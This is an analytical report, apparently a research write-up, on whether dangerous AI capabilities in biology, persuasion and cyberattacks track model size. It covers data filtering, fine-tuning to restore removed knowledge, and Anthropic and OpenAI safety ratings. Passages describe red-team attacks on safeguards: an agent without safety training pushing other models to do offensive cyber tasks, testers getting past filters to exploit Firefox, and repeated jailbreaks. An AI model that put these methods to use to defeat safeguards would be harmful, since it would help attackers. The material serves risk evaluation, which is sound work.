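Without answer options, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the full set of questions, the strong filter lowered the model's score by 13 points. Llama 1B and 8B differ by 16 points on WMDP biology, so filtering had nearly as much effect as an eightfold change in size within that family. General scores barely changed, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the crude word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

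The amount of training affected scores more than the filter did. O'Brien's team trained its unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on WMDP biology, to save money for the filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on more than 25 times as many tokens, scored 72.4%. Scores on these questions therefore range from 40% to 72% among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a wider spread than FAR.AI found between the 1B and 405B Llama models.

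### Whether the missing knowledge stays missing

To test whether users could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien's team trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their initial training. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

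The team concedes that 300 million tokens is not many, and that someone able to start such training could easily continue it. It expects suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions, for example, cost over $200,000 to produce.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used a different measure and got a less reassuring result. The study took medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical, and measured how much medical text a filtered model then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and a model a ninth of that size needed slightly more. Learning the language of medical papers is probably easier than learning the facts in them, so this result does not contradict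 *Deep Ignorance*. But it means whether a filtered model counts as resistant depends on what the tester tries to restore.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger treatment, periodically training the model to predict medical text worse. Recovery then took three times as much text as with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and twenty times as much at 1 billion.

Filtering has a clearer limit when the user supplies the information. O'Brien's team prepared 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no defence worked when the testers both trained the models further and supplied the text.

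*Deep Ignorance* argues that a model adds little danger when it depends on search, because a person could search for the same information. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing if the model can combine many passages into a plan that its user could not have worked out alone.

### Separating dangerous from general ability

Later experiments tried to remove dangerous knowledge more precisely. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, losing a third of the model's margin over guessing, and general scores did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model already knew little about the subject, and Anthropic describes its size only as "medium". When the researchers added a second check,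 using the classifier that had best recognised harmful text in preliminary tests, WMDP scores rose slightly above those of the unfiltered model.

Removing whole documents from the training data also removes useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid only the medical tokens within each document. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing documents left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Hiding tokens left it no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

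These factors can be converted into parameter counts. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count:

equivalent parameter count = actual parameter count ÷ √(compute factor)

On medical text, the 1.8B model trained with document filtering was therefore equivalent to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and the one trained with token filtering to an unfiltered model of about 21 million. The second figure is extrapolated, because Rathi and Radford trained no model that small. The filtered models did not do noticeably worse on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. A model with a given parameter count can thus have very different effective sizes in different subjects.

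Filtering removes knowledge for all users, including those who need it to develop vaccines. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to confine that knowledge to small, removable modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology text, the virology module learned from it while the general weights stayed mostly frozen. Deleting the module afterwards removed nearly as much ability as never training on the text. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, one training run produced a model with 16 possible configurations. In principle, two configurations of almost the same size could fall on opposite sides of a hazard threshold.

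Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models, hopes to use such a separation to make open releases safer. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* disputes the common assumption that dangerous abilities appear automatically as models become more intelligent. In biology, the company argues, much of the necessary knowledge consists of specific protocols, reagents and results, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily infer. This fits the evidence that recall of rare facts improves little without more parameters. But Thinking Machines calls the idea a hypothesis and supports it with *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's filtering experiment, not an experiment of its own.

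### Whether filtering would work at frontier scale

The controlled experiments with published sizes stop at 6.9 billion parameters, and their results have mixed implications for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back by a greater proportion of their compute in the filtered subject. Roland and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but their larger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than their smaller ones. A hazard threshold is an absolute level, so a large filtered model could cross it even if filtering had set it back further than it would a small one.

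Stronger reasoning might also let a model work out what the filter removed. A commenter on a post by O'Brien argued that a model must not be very intelligent if filtering can so easily keep it ignorant, since it should be able to infer the rest from general chemistry and biology. Thinking Machines acknowledges the same possibility. The argument is stronger for general principles than for experimental results that nobody could deduce. Tests on small models with weak reasoning cannot show whether stronger models could fill in what was removed.

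OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a partial test of data filtering at a larger size. OpenAI filtered biosecurity text from the training data, but the model's WMDP biology score was still within 0.1 points of the best in Meta's tests. The filter clearly left most of the knowledge that WMDP covers, though outsiders cannot tell how much effect it had without an unfiltered version for comparison. O'Brien has said that the positive results elsewhere are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones, and has called for more public research.

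Such research is expensive even for models far below the frontier. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* used a computing contract worth $476,000. Stella Biderman, one of the study's authors, told Fortune (2025) that large AI companies could afford the work but reveal almost nothing about how they train their models.

Knowledge of cyberattacks may be harder to filter out than knowledge of biology because attackers and defenders need to know many of the same things. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could attack a computer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate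 them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien's team suggests this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as writing toxic text does not need precise knowledge. If so, filtering would probably do little to limit persuasion, which draws on ordinary language and widely available facts.

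### Political persuasion and model size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

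The open models ranged from Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 405 billion. The closed models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. Their parameter counts are secret, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by estimated training compute. The table compares the effect of scale with other influences.

| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
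| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical chat training | 1.83 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 2.32 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

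The open models give the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale because the researchers gave them all the same chat training. The Llama 3 models also trained on equal amounts of text, so for them ten times the compute means ten times the parameters. The expected gap between the two largest is:

1.83 × log₁₀(405 ÷ 70) ≈ 1.4 points

This supports the ordering claim, but the gap is small. It also makes it seem more likely that Llama 70B beat 405B on the phishing test because of how that test was designed.

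Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of scale among models that their developers had trained in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although outside estimates put the training compute of both well above GPT-4o's. The study also tested another version of GPT-4o, probably the same size, and the two versions' effects differed by more than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute.

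### A small model with persuasion training

The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a participant's mind. At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

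Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the 8B model matched GPT-4o with the help of a reward model that was itself a version of GPT-4o. A small reward model might work as well, but they did not test one. The 8B model's own weights did not change in this setup. When the researchers trained Llama's weights on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, they found no significant gain.

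Prompting needs no second model, and anyone can do it. Averaged across the models, the instruction to use facts and evidence increased the persuasive effect by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

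These gains come from paid survey participants, and people elsewhere may not stay in a long political discussion with a chatbot. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

### Whether persuasion has a hazard threshold

Developers disagree about whether their frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI's framework no longer includes it, but Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its own in September 2025.

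Human performance is one possible threshold for dangerous capability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. But whether this ability causes severe harm also depends on how many people a campaign reaches and what it persuades them to do.

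The separation claim cannot be tested for persuasion without an agreed threshold, but the experiments show that a model could easily cross one without changing size. If the threshold were a shift of eight points, Llama 3.1 8B would fall below it on its own and exceed it with the reward model.

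## Claude and Gemini: how soon smaller models reached the safety level of larger ones

There is no agreed hazard threshold for persuasion, but Anthropic has one for biological weapons and has applied it to its Claude models, with little change, since May 2025. Its decisions show how long each smaller tier stayed below a level a larger tier had already reached.

Haiku is the smallest Claude tier and Sonnet is the middle one. Opus was the top tier until April 2026, when Anthropic introduced the Mythos class above it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 ranks the classes by capability, not parameter count, and *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the June 2026 models, lists their parameter count as undisclosed. Google doesn't disclose the sizes of its Gemini models either. Both companies may also have changed a tier's size between generations.

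### How Anthropic's levels changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards and security measures. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models below that threshold got ASL-2.

Anthropic first applied version 3.0 of its policy to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview evaluations, this version places less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic now asks whether a model fits either of two threat models. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new and far more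 destructive ones.

CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold without the radiological and nuclear parts, and Anthropic considers its CB-1 safeguards at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones, so the two can reasonably count as one level. CB-2 is harder to track over time because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons.

The table uses the levels in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a public summary of its system cards. Fable and Mythos models with the same number have the same weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone.

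| Release | Model | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Precaution: Anthropic could not rule out the threshold |
| May 2025 | Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | Finding: below the threshold |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | Precaution, as for Opus 4 |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | Precaution: no clear rule-out |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Finding: weaker than Sonnet 4 on most tests |
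| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | Below ASL-4 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 | Below ASL-4 in biology |
| February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | At or below Opus 4.6 on automated tests |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | CB-1 safeguards | Access restricted because of cyber ability |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | CB-1 safeguards | Weaker than Mythos Preview; below CB-2 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | CB-1 | Same level as Opus 4.7 |
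| June 2026 | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | CB-1 | Extra safeguards on Fable for cyber and biology |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | CB-1 | Precaution, as for Sonnet 4.6 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | CB-1 | Precaution: stronger than earlier CB-1 models |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | Precaution, on the same grounds |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | Precaution: as capable as earlier CB-1 models |
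| September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1 | Close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | CB-1 | About equal to Sonnet 5, or better, on four automated tests |

The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are again one model with two sets of safeguards.

### The scores that separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4

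Claude 4 is the only release in the table in which Opus and Sonnet received different safety levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models gives the biology scores used in the decision.

In the main experiment, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing each group's score by the control group's.

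In the two virology tasks, the models acted as agents and had to design both the workflow and the laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus. A score below 0.50 would rule out that a model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, a score above 0.80 would count as reaching it, and a score in between would require more evidence.

| Test | Threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in attack planning | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
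| Virology task 1 | Rule-out below 0.50; reached above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 was below the 2.8× limit in the planning trial, and only one of its four scores crossed the line that pointed to ASL-3. Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3, which was sensible with such small groups. The control group's score had a margin of 13 points either way, and if it had been 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.9×. Specialists who questioned the models for three days also found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 "precautionary" and "provisional", and it never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

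Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 was a finding, but the scores behind it leave some doubt. Both of the model's virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme required more evidence. Anthropic found that evidence in the planning trial and in the judgment of the Deloitte specialists, who thought Sonnet 4 was about as capable as the older Sonnet 3.7. But the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one, so part of the gap between the two tiers may have come from the testing. All participants, whichever model they used, made errors serious enough to make their plans fail.

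Other tests did not separate the two models. Both beat the average expert score on the Virology Capabilities Test, as Sonnet 3.7 already had. Neither could design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also pass DNA sellers' screening.

### How long each tier took

Sonnet first received the higher safety level in September 2025, four months after Opus. Sonnet 4.5, the mid-sized model, did slightly better on several biology tests than Opus 4.1, the largest model, which had come out a month earlier. Sonnet 4.5 also beat earlier Claude models on two public cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym.

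Haiku followed in October 2026, 13 months after Sonnet and 17 months after Opus. These lags depend on release dates, because a tier cannot receive a new level until Anthropic releases a new model in it. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that the previous Haiku was version 4.5, almost a year older. A Haiku model trained in early 2026 might already have reached CB-1. The release dates only put limits on each lag:

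| Level | First model | Smaller tier still below | Smaller tier at the level | Possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 or CB-1 | Opus 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Up to 4 months |
| ASL-3 or CB-1 | Opus 4, May 2025 | Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | 5 to 17 months |

Prices give a rough clue about whether Anthropic simply made Haiku bigger. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens, and Willison gives the price of Haiku 5.5 as $0.10 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The new model splits the same text into about 25% more tokens, which offsets a little of the cut. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the average saving at around 75%. A much larger model would be hard to sell at that price, although better chips, a sparser mixture-of-experts design or a lower profit margin could have helped lower the price.

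The lags also reflect Anthropic's decisions, which may not match the models' abilities. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether any model has passed the CB-1 threshold, so it has often compared each new model with earlier ones that it treated as dangerous as a precaution. It compared Haiku 5.5 with Sonnet 5, treated Sonnet 5 like Sonnet 4.6, and gave Sonnet 4.6 the same level as Opus 4.6. If the first Opus models were not dangerous, some later classifications would also be too strict.

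Anthropic also tested Haiku 5.5 less than the larger models. It ran only automated biology tests and left out the trials with human participants and experts because it judged that the model was not at the frontier. This makes the model's CB-1 classification even more clearly a precaution, and it means nobody can compare Haiku 5.5 with Opus 4 on the planning trial that mattered most in May 2025.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

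In April 2026, Anthropic made Mythos Preview available only to selected partners for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. After an initial prompt, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without further help. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the same skill.

Anthropic said that its safety policy did not require the restriction, and had noted in its assessment of Opus 4.5 that the policy contained no formal thresholds for cyber capability. The company therefore withheld its most capable model because of what it had observed in testing.

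One test, CyberGym, compares Mythos Preview with smaller models that were already public. Each model gets a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the more than 1,500 tasks, Opus 4.6 on 67% and Sonnet 4.6 on 65%.

The two-point gap between Opus and Sonnet could be chance, but the 16-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus is too large for that. Any threshold from 68% to 83% would have separated Mythos Preview from both. Even so, the public models could reproduce about four-fifths as many flaws as Mythos Preview. CyberGym also doesn't test the harder skill that worried Anthropic, finding flaws that nobody has described. Outside researchers later tested small models on that skill.

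The restriction on this class of model lasted two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. The release included automated filters that detect requests about topics including cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's own apps pass those requests to an Opus model. Partners with approved uses could apply for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without those restrictions. From then on, access to the most dangerous abilities depended on the customer rather than the model's size.

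For some attackers, the larger model became harder to misuse. Anthropic built an agent from a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training and had it try to get other Claude models to carry out offensive cyber tasks, over as many as 400 turns. The agent completed most of the tasks with Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

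Outside testers found the filters strong but not perfect. Trajectory Labs, working mainly with Opus 4.8 behind very similar filters, spent five days adapting an earlier method and then exploited a flaw in Firefox. The filters are separate from the model, so publishing the weights of Fable 5 would mean publishing Mythos 5.

### A newer line between the tiers

Anthropic has also introduced an intermediate step in biology, below CB-2, by giving Fable 5 broader filters that restrict research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Opus 5, released a month later, did not get these filters, but Opus 5.5 did in September 2026. Opus therefore lagged the Mythos class by at most three months, similar to Sonnet's four-month lag behind Opus in 2025.

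Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the ordinary CB-1 safeguards. Anthropic estimates that both are well below Opus 5.5 in their ability to develop new weapons, and found that both struggled with long, open-ended research. Yet on Anthropic's general capability index, which combines many tests, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.9 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.1.

Two tests of ordinary protein engineering show how much the gap depends on the task. In the first, a model designs new proteins to meet a set of requirements. In the second, it uses past laboratory results to rank new designs.

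| Model | Designing proteins | Ranking designs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Opus 5 | 42.4% | 48.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.2% | 41.3% |

Sonnet 5 scored less than half of what Opus 5 did on protein design but was only seven points behind on ranking. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were close on both. A threshold based on protein design might separate Opus 5 from Sonnet 5, but it would have to be set very precisely to separate Mythos 5 from Opus 5, and it would then place Opus 5 on the more dangerous side.

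Anthropic judges that none of these models has reached CB-2, though after Mythos 5.1 it held this view "with some uncertainty". For the two smaller 5.5 models, it argued mainly that they are weaker than models it had already judged to be below CB-2. OpenAI used the same argument for the smaller GPT-5.6 models.

### Where a smaller tier scored higher

That argument usually works, but not on every test. In one part of a test related to novel weapons, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic did not consider it more dangerous overall.

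A larger reversal occurred in tests of political influence. Anthropic took versions of its models with reduced safety training, gave them simulated social media tools, and told them to run two campaigns, one to discourage voting and one to inflame social divisions. In both, Mythos 5 met fewer of the 70 success criteria than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. Both models would still have needed a person to direct many of the steps.

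Google's lower-tier Gemini 3 Flash also did better than Gemini 3 Pro on the toxin-design test described earlier. That test is not tied to any level in the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind uses to assess dangerous capability, so the result does not show when Flash reached a level that Pro had already reached.

### What the lags imply for the separation and stability claims

The largest Claude model and the next size down were on different sides of the ASL-3 or CB-1 threshold only in the Claude 4 generation. They shared a level in the 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5 generations. In mid-2026 the two sizes differed again, when Fable 5 was above the threshold for stricter biology safeguards and Opus 5 was below it. This gap closed with Opus 5.5. Judging by CyberGym, Mythos Preview probably was separated from the next size down in cyberattack capability, though Anthropic had set no threshold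 in advance.

The evidence on whether the required parameter count is stable is less direct because the models' parameter counts are secret. Sonnet reached Opus's safety level within four months and Haiku reached it within 17, as one would expect if the required count were falling. Anthropic could have produced the same pattern by making the models in each tier larger, but the steep cut in Haiku's price makes that explanation unlikely for Haiku.

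By Anthropic's own assessment, withholding only Opus would have been enough for Claude 4. Four months later, the same rule would have allowed the release of the next Sonnet, which Anthropic could not clear.

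## GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2: three sizes tested against the same thresholds

Anthropic usually released its smaller models months after the larger ones, so the lags in its ratings partly reflect release dates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family allows a cleaner comparison because the company released three sizes together in July 2026 and judged them against the same thresholds. Sol was the largest, Terra the middle size and Luna the smallest. GPT-6 followed in September and GPT-6.2 in November, both with a new top tier called Astra.

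### What High and Critical mean

In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice useful help making a known threat, and Critical if it helps make a dangerous new one. The cybersecurity levels depend mainly on how well defended the target is and how little a person has to do.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

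- It can find zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't know about) and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems and without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

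For biology, OpenAI ran four tests linked to the High level and three linked to Critical, each with an indicative threshold. The result on a majority of the Critical tests determines whether a model is treated as Critical. When OpenAI updated two of the models in August, it skipped one Critical test because the models had already scored below the thresholds on the other two.

### Three sizes with the same rating

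OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in both biology and cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement. It said this was the first time that "smaller and faster members of a model family" had received a High rating in any area.

That seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier High rating for GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT. The likely explanation is that OpenAI did not count Instant as a smaller size. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 came in three levels (Pro, Thinking and Instant), while GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August updates, says that Luna beat GPT-5.5 Instant on health questions "despite its smaller size", so Instant was larger than Luna, though OpenAI has published neither parameter count.

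The next table gives the best GPT-5.6 score on each of the four High tests in biology. It also gives the next generation's Sol and Luna scores, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to show the gap between two tiers. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.5 (Sol) | 50.6 | 49.1 |
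| Errors in published protocols | 54 | 43.5 (Sol) | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80 | 84.1 (Terra) | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.0 (Sol) | 45.3 | 38.6 |

All three GPT-5.6 sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, exceeded the virology threshold, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, so that threshold cannot distinguish between them. In the GPT-6 generation, Luna scored less than two points below Sol on virology and seven to ten points below it on the other tests. The tests have only 60 to 322 questions, so none of these gaps is clearly larger than chance. But Sol scored higher on all four tests, so it is probably somewhat better.

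The tacit-knowledge test is the only one where the larger models did not score higher. Terra had the highest score in July, and in August the updated Luna scored 82.97%, above the updated Sol. Two reversals on the same 60 questions probably mean that the test no longer distinguishes between the sizes, not that the smaller models know more.

GPT-6 Sol and Luna each passed only two of the four tests, yet OpenAI kept both at High. OpenAI describes the biology ratings as precautionary and says that laboratory studies with human participants might change them. The shared rating is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could not rule out High capability in the smaller models, but weaker evidence that they would help a novice build a weapon.

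### A clearer order in cybersecurity

OpenAI chose the 63 challenges in its capture-the-flag set because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. Sol solved 96.7% of them. Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. All three exceeded the High threshold.

The three models ranked in a similar order on ExploitGym. Each of its 869 challenges gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model must use them to build an attack that runs unauthorised code. Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and Terra about as well as GPT-5.5, with Sol ahead of both. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity, so it would have been hard to justify a lower rating for smaller models that matched them.

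Sol and Luna performed differently in the August tests despite their common rating. OpenAI found that the updated Sol exceeded the High threshold on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reliably break into web applications, but the updated Luna did not. OpenAI also ran both on 13 simulated networks, counting a network as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Sol passed 10 of the 12 networks for which it has results, and Luna passed 8 of 13. One of the networks that only Luna failed required reverse-engineering a program, and another required evading detection software.

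Luna therefore seems to be barely within the High range. If OpenAI had required a model to pass both CVE-Bench and the capture-the-flag set, the August Luna would have missed High and Sol would have reached it.

Size made more difference to the safeguards than to the release. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered all three sizes together to a small group of trusted partners. Sol and Terra then received a new type of filter that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, while Luna kept an updated version of the older filters. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) in every round of cyber testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more.

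### Thinking longer as a substitute for size

OpenAI plots many of its scores against reasoning effort. An attacker can choose the highest setting, so a smaller model should be judged by whether its best score reaches that of a larger one. More reasoning effort can get it there only if its score doesn't level off first.

The GPT-6 family provides the clearest comparison. The table gives percentage scores on five cyber tests. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and the other scores come from OpenAI.

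| Test | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 100 | 81.7 | 43.4 |
| ExploitBench, only flaws disclosed June to August 2026 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in JavaScript engines) | 85.4 | 66.3 | 34.2 |
| ExploitGym | 42.4 | 22.1 | 11.6 |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of confinement software) | 45.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

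Astra, the largest of the three models, scored 100% on ExploitBench at the lowest effort OpenAI tested, while Sol and Luna scored lower even at their highest. Memorization may have helped Astra, since many of the flaws were already public when OpenAI trained it. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from the following year and used that instead. A version of the test with recent flaws largely avoids this problem, and on it Astra scored nearly six times as high as Sol.

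Larger models may also need fewer tokens to solve a problem. On a test of reverse-engineering software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

Thinking time changes the ranking of the two Sol models. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol does better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both use a similar number of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol can use far more tokens, and its best score is 30.3%, against 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. On SEC-Bench Pro, the two are about equal at similar token counts, but GPT-5.6 Sol reaches a higher maximum of 79.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore be the better choice for an attacker only if the attacker had a large budget.

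These results differ from the gpt-oss pair's, where longer thinking let the smaller model catch up in competition mathematics. Writing an exploit also depends on reasoning, but it involves a long series of decisions, and an early mistake can waste all the thinking that follows. That may be why effort makes up for less of the difference between tiers.

A smaller model can also make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then over k attempts:

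chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has an 81% chance of passing a simulated network in 16 attempts. OpenAI's scoring on those networks therefore hides much of the difference between a reliable model and an erratic one. A failure is also weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time, but someone who made 100 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed. Cheap models make that many attempts affordable, provided that failed attempts don't alert the target.

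### When a rule-out for the larger model covers the smaller ones

OpenAI tested only Sol for Critical cyber capability in July. It gave the model the source code of widely used, well-protected software and a system that could pursue many lines of research in parallel for days. OpenAI wrote that the targets included the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found plausible flaws in how the programs handle memory, and in some cases gained partial control of the programs. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

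OpenAI then extended the finding to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and scored lower on related tests, such as the capture-the-flag set. This reasoning holds if Sol is below the Critical threshold and neither smaller model can do anything Critical that Sol cannot.

The second premise, the ordering claim, has good evidence behind it in cybersecurity. Terra and Luna ranked below Sol on both the capture-the-flag set and ExploitGym. OpenAI's explanation of Sol's failure also supports the claim. Sol searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning a crash into a controlled attack. Running Luna many more times would mainly widen the search, so its lower cost would probably not make up for its weaker judgment.

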